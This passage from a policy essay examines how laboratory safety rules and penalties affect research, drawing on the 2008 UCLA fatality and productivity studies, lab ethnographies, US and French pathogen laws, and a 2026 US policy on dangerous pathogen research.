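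A real safety procedure might have a stronger effect than the tournament's guidelines. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose a loose form of process accountability, closer to the advice a trainee doctor gets on diagnosis than to the steps of an assembly line. A forecaster could depart from the guidelines on a particular question and defend her choice in writing. The researcher with the vapour cannot defend a departure this way under the steam rule. But Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to work best where standard practice is closely linked to results, as it probably is for steam sterilisation of ordinary equipment.

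### From low scores to legal penalties

Forecasters who ignored the guidelines risked only a low score, and participants in the phone experiment could miss out on a small bonus. Ederer and Manso's laboratory experiment on pay came closer to a real sanction because some participants faced a threat of termination, which the experimenters found could weaken the incentive to explore. But losing one's place in an experiment is very different from losing a licence or being prosecuted.

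The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. A severe penalty should produce more conformity than a low score does. But mistakes in these experiments harmed nobody, while a researcher who handles dangerous organisms may already be cautious for her colleagues' sake. If so, a penalty would change her behavior less.

The participants also differed from the people who work under safety rules. Most were students, who lacked the years of practice needed to judge whether a prescribed rule was good. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* is unusual because it tested professional regulators as well as students, but regulators oversee other people's work. Safety specialists might depart from a procedure more skilfully than students would, or they might be more confident in a bad idea.

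The experiments also provide little evidence about a chilling effect. Someone predicting the popularity of phones has to answer every time, whereas a researcher who fears a penalty can study something else. The forecasters could quit, and among those working alone, 78 per cent of the process group stayed in the tournament, compared with 86 per cent of the outcome group. The difference was smaller in teams (81 and 85 per cent), and tedious scoring could explain the difference as easily as fear.

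## How did university laboratories respond when safety rules were tightened?

After December 2008, chemists at the University of California had much more at stake than the participants in these experiments. That month, a researcher suffered fatal burns in a laboratory at the Los Angeles campus (UCLA). Prosecutors later charged her professor, and the university tightened its safety rules on every campus. Economists have since compared the output of several hundred of the university's laboratories before and after these events.

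### The death of Sheharbano Sangji

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant in Patrick Harran's organic chemistry laboratory, was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a highly flammable liquid, from a bottle to a flask. The plunger came out of the syringe and the liquid burst into flames. She was not wearing a lab coat, and her synthetic sweater caught fire. She died on 16 January 2009.

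According to Galasso, Luo and Zhu's *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (2023), California's workplace regulator concluded in December 2009 that Sangji had not received the training the state required. Its investigators also found that UCLA's safety office knew that staff in virtually all laboratories routinely worked without lab coats, and that it regarded this as part of the culture. In December 2011 the Los Angeles district attorney charged Harran and the university's governing board with wilful violation of safety regulations, in the first criminal case against a university professor over laboratory safety.

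The university settled in July 2012, accepting responsibility and promising specific safety practices on all its campuses. Harran, who faced up to four and a half years in prison, settled in June 2014. He agreed to do 800 hours of community service, pay $10,000 to a burn centre and teach chemistry to inner-city school graduates for five years. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018.

In this case, working without a coat was a routine shortcut, and the missing training was neglect. Nobody was testing a safer way to handle the chemical, so the prosecution did not punish the kind of experiment that critics of prescriptive rules want to protect. It could still have frightened chemists who were planning one.

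Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, who all worked on safety or research administration at UCLA, describe the university's new regime in *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (2014). Safety inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 2,000 in 2009 and 4,500 in 2012. Many were repeat visits, because between 85 and 95 per cent of laboratories needed another inspection after 30 days. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012. From autumn 2010, inspectors also made unannounced visits to check protective clothing. Anyone who handled a hazardous substance without the right protection had to correct this immediately or stop work, and a laboratory that left a serious violation uncorrected for 48 hours risked closure.

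The university also extended its requirement for written procedures to about 1,000 chemicals. For each one, a laboratory had to describe its experiment and explain how it would handle, store and dispose of the substance. This rule was management-based, unlike the prescriptive requirement to wear a coat. A chemist who wanted to try a safer technique could presumably rewrite the laboratory's procedure, as long as it still met the safety office's specifications. Several researchers found the paperwork so cumbersome that they threw out chemicals they no longer used rather than write procedures for them.

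Researchers at first reacted with "skepticism and resistance", according to Gibson and colleagues. Many of them did not know the safety policies, and the safety staff understood little or nothing about the experiments. As inspectors left, the safety office replaced them with people who had research backgrounds, including several with doctorates in chemistry and other sciences. This suggests that a regulator can sometimes gain the expertise it lacks, at least when it works for the same university as the researchers.

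Many scientists expected the rules to slow their work. Imke Schröder, one of the three UCLA staff members, remembered some of them calling the amount of paperwork "staggering", according to a news report on a chemical-safety mailing list from ILPI (2023). In a survey of about 2,400 scientists that *Nature* and UCLA published in 2013, a fifth said that safety rules had hurt their productivity. Respondents most often named "time and hassle factors" as the barrier to improving safety. But 30 per cent had witnessed a laboratory injury that needed medical attention.

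### When does safety work hinder research?

Galasso and colleagues begin with a model of a head of laboratory who divides her effort between research, r, and safety, s. She gains

r − δ(1 − s)

where 1 − s is the risk that remains in the laboratory and δ (delta) is what she expects accidents to cost her. That cost includes legal liability, damage to her reputation and her concern for her staff. Her effort costs her

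s²/2 + r²/2 + ρsr

The parameter ρ (rho), which lies between −1 and 1, represents how safety work affects research. If ρ is positive, safety work makes research harder, for example by using up time. If ρ is negative, safety work makes research easier, perhaps because fewer accidents interrupt it or because good students prefer to join a safe laboratory. If ρ is zero, either safety work and research don't affect each other or these effects cancel out.

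Her best research effort is r = 1 − ρs, where s is her safety effort. With no minimum requirement, her best safety effort is (δ − ρ)/(1 − ρ²). Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 0.2 and that the prosecution of a colleague raises δ from 0.5 to 0.8. Her safety effort doubles from 0.31 to 0.63, and her research effort falls by about 7 per cent, from 0.94 to 0.88. Her research would fall by exactly as much if the university instead ordered her to raise her safety effort to the same level, because research output in the model depends on how much safety work she does, whether she does it out of fear or because a rule requires it.

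The model leaves out safety research. Each hour of effort counts as either research or safety, and an hour of safety work reduces the risk by a known amount, so nobody can discover a better precaution. The model can show whether following safety rules takes time away from chemistry, but it can't show a chilling effect on experiments with the precautions themselves.

### A small and uncertain fall in output

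To estimate the effect, Galasso and colleagues collected the 50,341 articles published from 2004 to 2017 by 592 chemistry laboratories at the University of California, excluding Harran's. Chemistry PhD students sorted the laboratories into 512 "wet" ones, which do experiments with chemical or biological substances, and 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computation. The new rules hardly affected the dry laboratories, so their output shows roughly what would have happened without the accident.

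The dry laboratories published about 6.3 papers a year before 2009 and 9.2 afterwards. If the gap between wet and dry laboratories had stayed the same, the wet ones would have published about 8.9 a year after 2009. Galasso and colleagues estimated that the wet laboratories published 0.28 fewer than that, a fall of about 3 per cent that they could not distinguish from zero. They also found no clear change in highly cited papers.

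Chemistry World's *Research productivity is not a hostage to good safety in the lab* overstates the result when it reports that the paper debunks the common view of safety as a tax on research. The standard error of the estimate is 0.488, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 papers a year to a gain of about 0.7, or from −14 to +8 per cent. Galasso and colleagues cite earlier work in which laboratories that unexpectedly lost equipment published about 15 per cent less. The California data make a loss that large unlikely, but they are compatible with a loss of 10 per cent.

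The same comparison at other American universities found an effect of about zero, with much less uncertainty. Some of those universities reviewed their safety practices after the accident, but most had not gone through California's changes, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of the alarm the case caused.

Output in the wet laboratories dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered. Galasso and colleagues read this as consistent with a small chilling effect that faded as laboratories developed routines and the safety office simplified its forms, though the dip may also be due to chance. Their sample excludes people who stayed away altogether, such as a chemist who decided against opening an experimental laboratory in California.

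### Fewer flammable and unfamiliar chemicals

Researchers could publish as much as before but choose different experiments. To check whether they did, Galasso and colleagues looked up the compounds in each UCLA paper and marked as dangerous those carrying the word "danger" under the international labelling system for chemicals. On average, UCLA's wet laboratories did not reduce their use of dangerous compounds relative to its dry laboratories.

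A small group of laboratories responded. Of the 42 wet laboratories active at UCLA throughout the period, eight had relied most heavily on dangerous compounds before the accident. The table shows how their yearly output changed after 2008, relative to the other 34.

| Type of paper | Change in papers per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All papers in the chemical database | −0.31 | 0.78 |
| Referring to dangerous compounds | −1.17 | 0.49 |
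| Referring to flammable compounds | −0.97 | 0.48 |
| Referring to acutely toxic compounds | −0.30 | 0.39 |
| Referring to explosive compounds | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Referring to dangerous compounds new to UCLA | −0.63 | 0.25 |

The falls in dangerous, flammable and unfamiliar dangerous compounds are each at least twice their standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall in flammable compounds was largest in 2013 and 2014, just after the university's settlement, and faded after 2015.

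The eight laboratories also became less likely to use any dangerous compound that nobody at UCLA had used before. The chance of their doing so in a given year fell by 17 percentage points, about 40 per cent of the average. Their use of unfamiliar *safe* compounds did not fall. This matters for the argument about penalties because a chemist looking for a less hazardous substitute would often try an unfamiliar safe compound.

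Galasso and colleagues then measured whether the laboratories' topics had changed. They used a language model to convert each paper's abstract into a list of 768 numbers, then calculated how similar each new paper was to the average of the same laboratory's papers from before the accident, with a score of 1 being the closest possible match. Across all papers, the eight laboratories moved no closer to their earlier work than the other laboratories did. They did stay closer to it in their most hazardous projects. Relative to the other laboratories, their similarity score rose by 0.04 among papers in which more than half of the compounds were dangerous, and by 0.12 among those in which every compound was.

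Manso's theory predicts something like this, since people who expect to be penalized for early failures return to familiar methods. It is harder to judge whether the change was a loss. Some of the abandoned projects may have been valuable, but avoiding unfamiliar flammable chemicals is also a sensible way to prevent burns, and the study includes no injury data. The results are also fragile, because they depend on eight laboratories and the comparison of papers with only dangerous compounds uses 65 yearly observations.

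Another explanation is the green chemistry movement, which encourages chemists to use fewer hazardous substances. Galasso and colleagues consider this unlikely because fewer than 50 papers in their sample mentioned green chemistry, and because the decline was in flammable compounds, like the one that killed Sangji, rather than in compounds that harm the environment.

The evidence does not separate the effects of fear of liability from those of the new rules' burden. Safety officers recalled that many heads of laboratories were "terrified" immediately after the accident and speculated about whether Harran would go to jail. UCLA tightened its rules in the same months and began to pay for protective equipment, which made safety work cheaper. Some other campuses, such as UC Davis, did not greatly increase training and inspections until after the 2012 settlement, and the slight dip in output outside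 UCLA came several years after the accident. That timing hints that the rules, rather than fear, caused the dip. But prosecutors had filed their charges only seven months before the settlement, so fear could also explain it, and the dip is too small to be strong evidence either way.

The economists also did not count experiments on safety practice separately. A published comparison of two ways of transferring tert-butyllithium would have counted as just one of the 50,341 papers, so such comparisons could have stopped completely without visibly changing the estimates.

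### What people did at the bench

It is also hard to tell from publication records whether researchers followed the rules. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) examines this closely in a large university laboratory that studied blood diseases and cancer. Joelle Evans observed the laboratory for 17 months, starting in 2009, usually for two or three days a week. She followed its members through their experiments and interviewed 30 of them. She and Susan Silbey then identified 230 events involving safety, from which they drew 33 recurring practices.

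Whether the scientists complied depended on what a hazard threatened. The official rules dealt mainly with harm to people's bodies and the environment. The scientists worried about these too, but also about contaminating experiments and losing their colleagues' trust. In 15 of the 33 practices, all of these were at stake, and the scientists expected everyone to comply every time. For example, the law required them to record each use of radioactive material in a logbook. When one researcher found an unrecorded radioactive spill in a shared oven, he checked the logbook and then emailed the whole laboratory to find the person responsible.

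For six practices, the scientists followed the official rule only when they thought it necessary. Experienced researchers put on a lab coat only for work they considered particularly dangerous, so others took a coat as a warning to keep away. Newcomers who always wore one met with sarcasm. One technician's mentor told her that coats restricted quick movements and made spills more likely.

Nine practices were skilled habits the scientists had developed where there was no detailed rule to follow. One technician had learnt to open and close dozens of small tubes with one hand while using a pipette with the other, which kept toxic phenol vapour from escaping. The last three practices were mostly for show. For example, before the yearly inspection, a senior scientist used a marked stick to check that the shelves had the 18 inches of clearance below the ceiling that fire law required, but the clutter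 gradually returned afterwards.

This pattern is hard to explain by deterrence alone. Official inspections and training took place no more than once or twice a year, yet the same people followed one rule without exception and mocked another. Their own reasons for caution seem to have mattered more than the threat of punishment. Enforcement may still have shaped those reasons, since radiation work has a longer history of strict oversight. At UCLA, fewer than 5 per cent of radiation inspections led to an urgent repeat visit, compared with 27 to 38 per cent of general laboratory inspections.

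The laboratory's inventions also give only limited support to the premise that departing from rules improves safety practice. Most of them filled gaps in the rules, so the scientists could develop them without breaking any. The scientists did break a rule by leaving off their coats, but they learnt little from it. The mentor's claim about spills would be easy to test by counting spills with and without coats, but Evans and Silbey describe no such test. UCLA's chemists also had a custom of working without coats when Sangji's sweater caught fire. Evans and Silbey conclude that the mixture of rules and expertise made the laboratory's safety practices resilient, but they do not compare its injuries with those of a stricter laboratory.

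### Staying close to compliance

In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) studied how an American research university they call Eastern built a new safety system. From 2001 to 2007, they and a team of ethnographers observed meetings, offices and laboratories across the university. The Environmental Protection Agency had inspected Eastern in 1999 and recorded more than 3,000 violations in five days, although both the agency and the university considered all but one of them minor. Facing a fine, the university promised to create a management system for its more than 500 laboratories.

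The university hired safety coordinators to inspect the laboratories and correct bad practices. The coordinators had some laboratory experience but no specialist knowledge of the hazards, and the university's safety specialists mostly ignored them. The coordinators soon had to work out what counted as a clear corridor. City rules required corridors free of obstruction but let the inspector decide whether a particular object would impede an evacuation. Scientists kept freezers, bicycles and running experiments in the corridors and wanted to know how many feet to leave clear. The safety specialist could not give them a number because he judged each corridor separately. The question was urgent because a city inspector had recently ordered everyone out of a building until he was satisfied with its corridors.

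The ethnographers still saw corridors full of equipment, although Calfee and Craswell's theory might lead one to expect empty ones when the line was so vague and the sanction so severe. The coordinators handled uncertain rules by meeting every week to compare cases and by asking people across the university for advice. For example, they settled on a general policy, with local variations, for what could go down a laboratory sink. Huising and Silbey describe the result as "close to compliant".

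The coordinators also depended on the scientists' cooperation, so they preferred to teach and remind rather than punish. When the agency threatened the university with a fine, a researcher may therefore have received a reminder from a coordinator who wanted to stay on good terms with her. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, add that professors' status and outsiders' difficulty in understanding scientific work help laboratories evade rules.

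Both sets of observations ended before prosecutors charged Harran, so the scientists observed had not yet seen a professor face prison. UCLA's records show how far behaviour could change under heavier pressure. Inspectors found about 7 lab coat violations per 100 laboratory groups on their first unannounced visits, in late 2010, and 1 or fewer in 2011 and 2012. Glove violations fell tenfold between 2010 and 2012. Gibson and colleagues suggest that researchers may wear gloves partly to keep skin bacteria out of their experiments, which fits what Evans and Silbey saw. Coats do not protect experiments in this way, so training and enforcement probably explain more of the fall in coat violations than of the fall in glove violations.

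Even 7 violations per 100 groups was probably a great improvement on 2008, when staff in almost all laboratories routinely worked without lab coats. Most of the change had apparently happened before the first unannounced visit and more than a year before the criminal charges. Sangji's death, the new training and the early talk of prison could each have caused the change.

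## What happened to pathogen research when breaches became punishable?

American laws passed in 2001 and 2002 made it a crime to keep certain pathogens without permission, and microbiologists have risked prison for violations since then. The more than fivefold rise in the cost of producing a paper on anthrax, which critics of the laws often cite, is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because research on an unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. The evidence that laboratories destroyed samples and gave up projects is firmer, but the burden of complying seems to explain this better than fear of punishment does.

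### What the American rules punish

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law prohibited him from acquiring them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress passed a law in 1996, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register before they shipped or received the most dangerous pathogens.

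*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) explains how this first version fell short. Morse worked for CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed that version. After someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of all laboratories that had the bacterium. The list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had neither sent nor received anthrax since 1997 did not have to register.

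The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose. It also bars some people, such as anyone under indictment for a serious crime, from handling the listed agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 requires laboratories to register the listed agents they possess, use or transfer. Knowingly possessing one without registration can lead to up to five years in prison.

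The select agent list contained 65 pathogens and toxins when Morse wrote, among them Ebola virus, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and several crop diseases. The FBI vets everyone who has access to them. The National Academies note that laboratories keep inventories and must report any theft, loss or release. A hospital that finds a select agent in a patient has seven days after the patient's care ends to transfer or destroy the specimen, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*.

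The prison terms therefore apply mainly to people who hold a pathogen without authorization. A registered laboratory handles its pathogens largely according to a biosafety plan it writes itself, so this part of the regime is management-based. A laboratory that breaks the handling rules risks losing its registration or paying a civil fine, which the 2002 Act capped at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. A registered microbiologist who tried a new way of changing gloves without permission would be very unlikely to go to prison for it.

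Some experiments need the government's approval in advance. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that when CDC published its rule in December 2002, provisions banning certain types of experiment were among the first things to alarm science advocates. One restricted type is making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors or vets rely on to control it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison paid a $40,000 fine after one of its laboratories made antibiotic-resistant *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis, without approval. This restriction does not cover tests of gloves, filters or disinfectants.

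### The Butler case

The first prosecutions frightened scientists. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described audible fear among prominent American bioscientists and said the cases had shown that the government was serious about enforcing the laws.

The best-known defendant was Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. He then signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed them, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Most of these concerned money from his contracts with drug companies, and three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He was sent to prison for two years.

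None of the charges was about testing a safety practice, so the case is poor evidence that the law punishes safety research. It may have discouraged reporting, though, because the investigation began with Butler's own report. Laboratories did not stop reporting altogether. Morse cites a count of 727 reports between 2004 and 2010 (639 of releases, 88 of losses and none of theft), but nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

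### Fewer papers per dollar, but more papers

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how the laws had affected research. They compared the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola with the research money awarded. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the select agent list. The fourth column below applies the *Klebsiella* trend to the two select agents.

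| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Expected after 2002 on the *Klebsiella* trend | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 11 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 9 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | – | 1.5 times |

About two-fifths of the fall for anthrax and three-fifths of the fall for Ebola would be expected from the trend in unregulated research. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told *The Scientist* that the price of research had risen by a factor of maybe 5 for anthrax and 2 for Ebola (Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Relative to *Klebsiella*, the factors are 3.7 and 1.5.

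Even the smaller figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. The number of papers published each year rose markedly after 2002, so funding must have grown even faster, and more than fivefold for anthrax. A field that receives so much money so quickly will probably spend much of it on buildings, equipment and training before any papers appear. Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Animal experiments in high containment are very expensive, and universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. *Klebsiella* research probably had no comparable increase in funding, so the comparison with it can't remove these effects.

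Other measures in the study do not suggest that the field was declining. After 2002, more organisations took part, they collaborated more, and new authors joined. Many of these new authors soon left, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, but Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

The evidence on collaboration with foreign scientists is harder to interpret. Co-authorship between American and foreign scientists grew in Ebola research and shrank in anthrax research, but the anthrax decline occurred only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. If the rules on possession had caused the decline, one would expect it in the work that required possessing those bacteria.

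### Destroyed samples and abandoned projects

Some laboratories destroyed their microbes in response to the select agent rules. *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List* (Casadevall and Imperiale, 2010) reports at least 13 confirmed cases, based on a questionnaire sent to microbiologists. Imperiale acknowledged that the survey could not show how common the practice was and might have missed cases.

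KUNC's *Curbs on pathogens pose dilemma for scientists* (2011) describes how Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist at the University of Nebraska, had spent a few years studying a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep. When the government added it to the list, she needed new security measures, including background checks on her staff. She could not get the money for them, so she destroyed her cultures. A government laboratory in Maryland kept duplicates, but Vidaver said that colleagues had destroyed samples that existed nowhere else.

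The CDC replied that it helps scientists move microbes to laboratories legally allowed to hold them, and that it has often helped pay for the shipping. Casadevall answered that busy doctors and researchers don't have time to arrange a transfer, so destroying the microbes is the easiest way to comply.

Vidaver obeyed the rule and gave up her cultures because she could not afford the security measures required to keep them. A grant for those measures would have let her continue, while a smaller penalty would have helped only if she had been willing to keep the cultures illegally. *Preserving US microbe collections sparks future discoveries* describes how collections also disappear for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as the owner's retirement or the end of a grant. Morse notes that nobody has established how many were already being lost this way.

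Destroying a pathogen collection can indirectly hold back safety research. Researchers need the strains of a bacterium to test whether a disinfectant kills them all, and the unusual strains may be the hardest to replace.

Some institutions have also stopped all work on select agents. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety staff, companies and public health officials. Interviewees said that the cost of security, staff vetting and growing paperwork had contributed to these decisions. Other institutions had kept their programmes but let fewer people join and cut back on visiting scientists. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people, and say that little if any quantitative data exist on lost research or expertise.

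In 2002, Brickley reported an official estimate that the new rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. According to Morse, just over 400 facilities had registered by the end of 2012. The estimate may have been too high, so the difference does not show that a thousand institutions quit.

### What researchers complain about

In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse summarises, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had used research money to pay for required security improvements. More than 20 per cent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist at Louisiana State University, told Grant that it was becoming "grossly impossible" to do meaningful research. Others said paperwork made their work take twice as long. They had to record exact volumes even when they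 moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory.

Some of these complaints include dates and durations, which makes them easier to check. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that in 1998 she had needed about a month to get clearance for the highest containment level. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a lower-level laboratory for training. Hensley's laboratory had also waited nine months for a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) gives similar figures for clearance: one or two months for medical and psychological screening, and between three and 24 months for a background investigation. But the Army adds its own rules, so not all of these delays are due to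 the select agent laws.

Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes a microbiologist in Arizona whose work on Valley fever, a lung disease that infects about 50,000 people a year, had stopped because of security clearance.

The survey that most directly addressed fear found that many researchers worried about breaking the rules by accident and damaging their careers, and 59 per cent said they would use an anonymous hotline for legal questions. Yet 93.4 per cent thought that the government should regulate select agents, so many evidently wanted the rules even though they feared them. Worry alone does not show that anyone dropped a useful experiment.

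Critics of the list have not always criticized oversight in general. In *Bioterrorism*, a year after documenting the destroyed collections, Imperiale and Casadevall (2011) called the American oversight system for life science research "functional and robust" and wrote that only money and ideas limited the pace of discovery.

### Prison terms in France

France adopted some of the strictest pathogen rules in the world after the American anthrax attacks. In 2023, the maximum penalties ranged from five to seven years in prison and from €375,000 to €750,000 in fines. Goossens (2024), in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*, describes what it was like to study anthrax under these rules.

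Scientists had to declare any sample that might contain a stretch of anthrax DNA more than 500 letters long, track it and store it in a restricted place. At first, this rule applied even if a harmless microbe contained the same sequence. A molecule found in every living cell could also count as a controlled substance if someone had purified it from anthrax. The authorities soon made the rules more precise. The episode supports the premise that rule-makers without expertise draw lines in the wrong places, but it also shows that scientists can get an obvious mistake corrected.

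Goossens reports that the rules led to the destruction of part of France's stock of microbes, though he gives no numbers and calls for a study. He suspects that people followed the letter of the rules more than their spirit because they feared prosecution. This is a direct claim about a chilling effect, but it rests on one scientist's experience. The Institut Pasteur ended its anthrax research in 2015. Goossens does not blame the rules for this, and he also mentions scarce money and a general shift to short projects.

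Germany would make a useful comparison because, as Morse explains, it passed no new biosecurity law after 2001 and kept relying on older laws about handling pathogens safely. If papers per euro had fallen there too, the American and French penalties would look less important, but Dias and colleagues studied only American research.

### What an accident can cost other people

The first argument for strict rules is that laboratory accidents can harm people outside the laboratory. In 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS at work. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. Nine people fell ill in all. Investigators suspected that the source was a batch of virus that staff had treated to kill it and then used outside high containment without checking that the treatment had worked. CDC's anthrax incident in 2014 began with a similar error, but anthrax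 does not normally spread from person to person.

In the steriliser example, stopping a dangerous test was worth losing some harmless ones if the harm it prevented was large enough. An outbreak could do far more harm than was assumed in that example, and its victims would have had no say in the experiment.

Specialists also make mistakes that a rule could have prevented. At Texas A&M University, a researcher without select agent approval caught brucellosis from a contaminated animal chamber in an approved laboratory. The university did not report the infection at the time and later paid a $1 million fine. Berger and colleagues recount that this case and the FBI's conclusion that an Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters led the government to tighten the rules again. A rule about who may enter a laboratory would be of little use if experts could waive it whenever they felt confident.

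This argument is much stronger for some pathogens than for others. Casadevall and Relman (2010), in *Microbial threat lists*, argue that such lists could make a country more vulnerable to attacks and epidemics by obstructing research on countermeasures. They accept that controls on smallpox make sense, because the virus no longer circulates and a terrorist would have to get it from a laboratory. But many select agents live in American soil and animals, where anyone with some training could collect them. The 2005 rules applied the same controls to every agent on the list. A 2010 order then led the government to pick out 13 agents for extra security. That improved the rules for the agents at the top of the list, but did not by itself remove any burden from someone like Vidaver.

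### The July 2026 policy

The newest American rules use research money as the main sanction. The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July follows Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, which suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. It covers seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it;
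3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The last three closely resemble categories that a federal advisory board drew up in 2006 and that the National Academies later used in a survey of scientists, but the consequences are new. The government will not fund research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after an independent federal body confirms that it falls outside the ban.

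Before applying for federal money, the scientist who leads a project must state in writing whether it falls into either category. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. If it later appears that a funded project may meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop work at once and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. After a breach, both the scientist and the university can lose their current federal grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

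The penalty applies to a "failure to recognize" dangerous research as well as to a failure to report it, so an honest misjudgement could end a career. The threshold is also unclear, because an outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and two experts could easily disagree about that. A careful scientist may avoid the whole area, an extreme form of the over-caution in Calfee and Craswell's theory. The duty to stop and report is still useful, because some dangerous results come as a surprise and the first person to see them usually has the most to lose by reporting them.

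Most tests of safety practices should fall outside the policy, because comparing two filters or counting the spores that survive a chemical vapour does not make a pathogen more dangerous. One exception is repeatedly exposing a virus to a disinfectant to find out whether tougher variants emerge, which might produce a more stable virus, the fourth outcome on the list. The result would matter a great deal to anyone who relies on that disinfectant.

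A scientist whose project has passed the independent review must follow an approved risk mitigation plan, which sets out changes to the experiment and other safeguards, such as limits on who may enter the laboratory. If she thinks of a better safeguard, she must take it to the university's review committee, which has at least five members with relevant expertise and reviews each plan at least once a year. The committee can modify the plan, but it must send any change to the funding agency for approval.

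This gives scientists a legal way to adopt a better practice, and experts control the first step. It is stricter than the system for American meat processors, whose plans need no advance approval. The independent body should finish its initial reviews within 90 days where practicable, but the policy sets no deadline for an agency to approve a change. The policy also has no separate provision for testing a safeguard on a small scale before adopting it. If approval takes months, a scientist who thinks of a modest improvement will probably keep the old safeguard.

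Agencies could fix this in their guidance, which they must issue to research institutions by 17 November 2026. The departments' own implementation rules are due by 16 January 2027, which is also the deadline for universities to set up their review committees. The 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous research stays in force until both the guidance and the review system are in place, so the delay holds up that research.

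The government defends the policy by arguing that the benefits of some research can never justify the risk, and it exempts purely computational work unless foreign entities of concern are involved. Objections to the policies it replaces apply at least as strongly to it. Berger and colleagues' interviewees complained that the older reviews of dual-use research (work that others could misuse) duplicated existing checks and stigmatised their field. Berger and colleagues also point out that the time such a policy takes depends on how many proposals somebody has to screen, not on how many turn out to be dangerous, and the new policy requires a check of every life sciences proposal for federal money.

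### How well tested are the safety practices themselves?

Standard biosafety practices do not rest on thorough experiments, so discouraging new experiments does more harm than it otherwise would. Laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels, each with its own equipment and procedures. The levels come from a federal manual of recommended practice, which draws heavily on expert judgement. The 1997 select agent rule incorporated an edition of the manual, which turned its recommendations into legal requirements.

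The evidence behind a safety procedure can be thin. For years, Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, sent out anthrax spores that it believed it had killed with radiation. In 2015, some were discovered to be alive, and they had reached dozens of laboratories. The Defense Department's review criticised Dugway's procedures but also found that scientists in general lacked the technical information needed to design a fully reliable way of killing the spores and checking that they were dead. Dugway's staff could therefore have followed the best available advice and still sent out live anthrax.

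Money for filling such gaps is scarce. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, which the White House set up to review the select agent programme, recommended in 2014 that the government support a programme of applied biosafety research. A scientist who funds such work from an ordinary grant has to take the money from her main project, in addition to what she already spends on security. Laboratory space is also scarce. Shurtleff and colleagues explain that, in the highest-containment laboratories, tests of drugs and vaccines for regulatory approval take priority and often share rooms with basic research. A comparison of two decontamination methods would have to compete with both for space.

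Many biosafety experiments can avoid the select agent rules by using a harmless relative of the pathogen. But somebody eventually has to confirm the result on the pathogen itself, and the required vetting, inventories and waiting times make that step slower and more expensive. The studies of publications did not count biosafety papers separately, so nobody knows whether the rules have prevented many of these experiments.

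The rules encourage safety research in one area, the inactivation of select agents. Under provisions CDC added in 2017, a laboratory that wants to treat killed material as unregulated needs data showing that its method works, including tests for surviving pathogens. Berger and colleagues observe more generally that institutions sometimes have to run new experiments to meet record-keeping or inspection requirements, and they count this as a burden of regulation. The experiments also produce knowledge about safety, at least if the laboratories publish their results.

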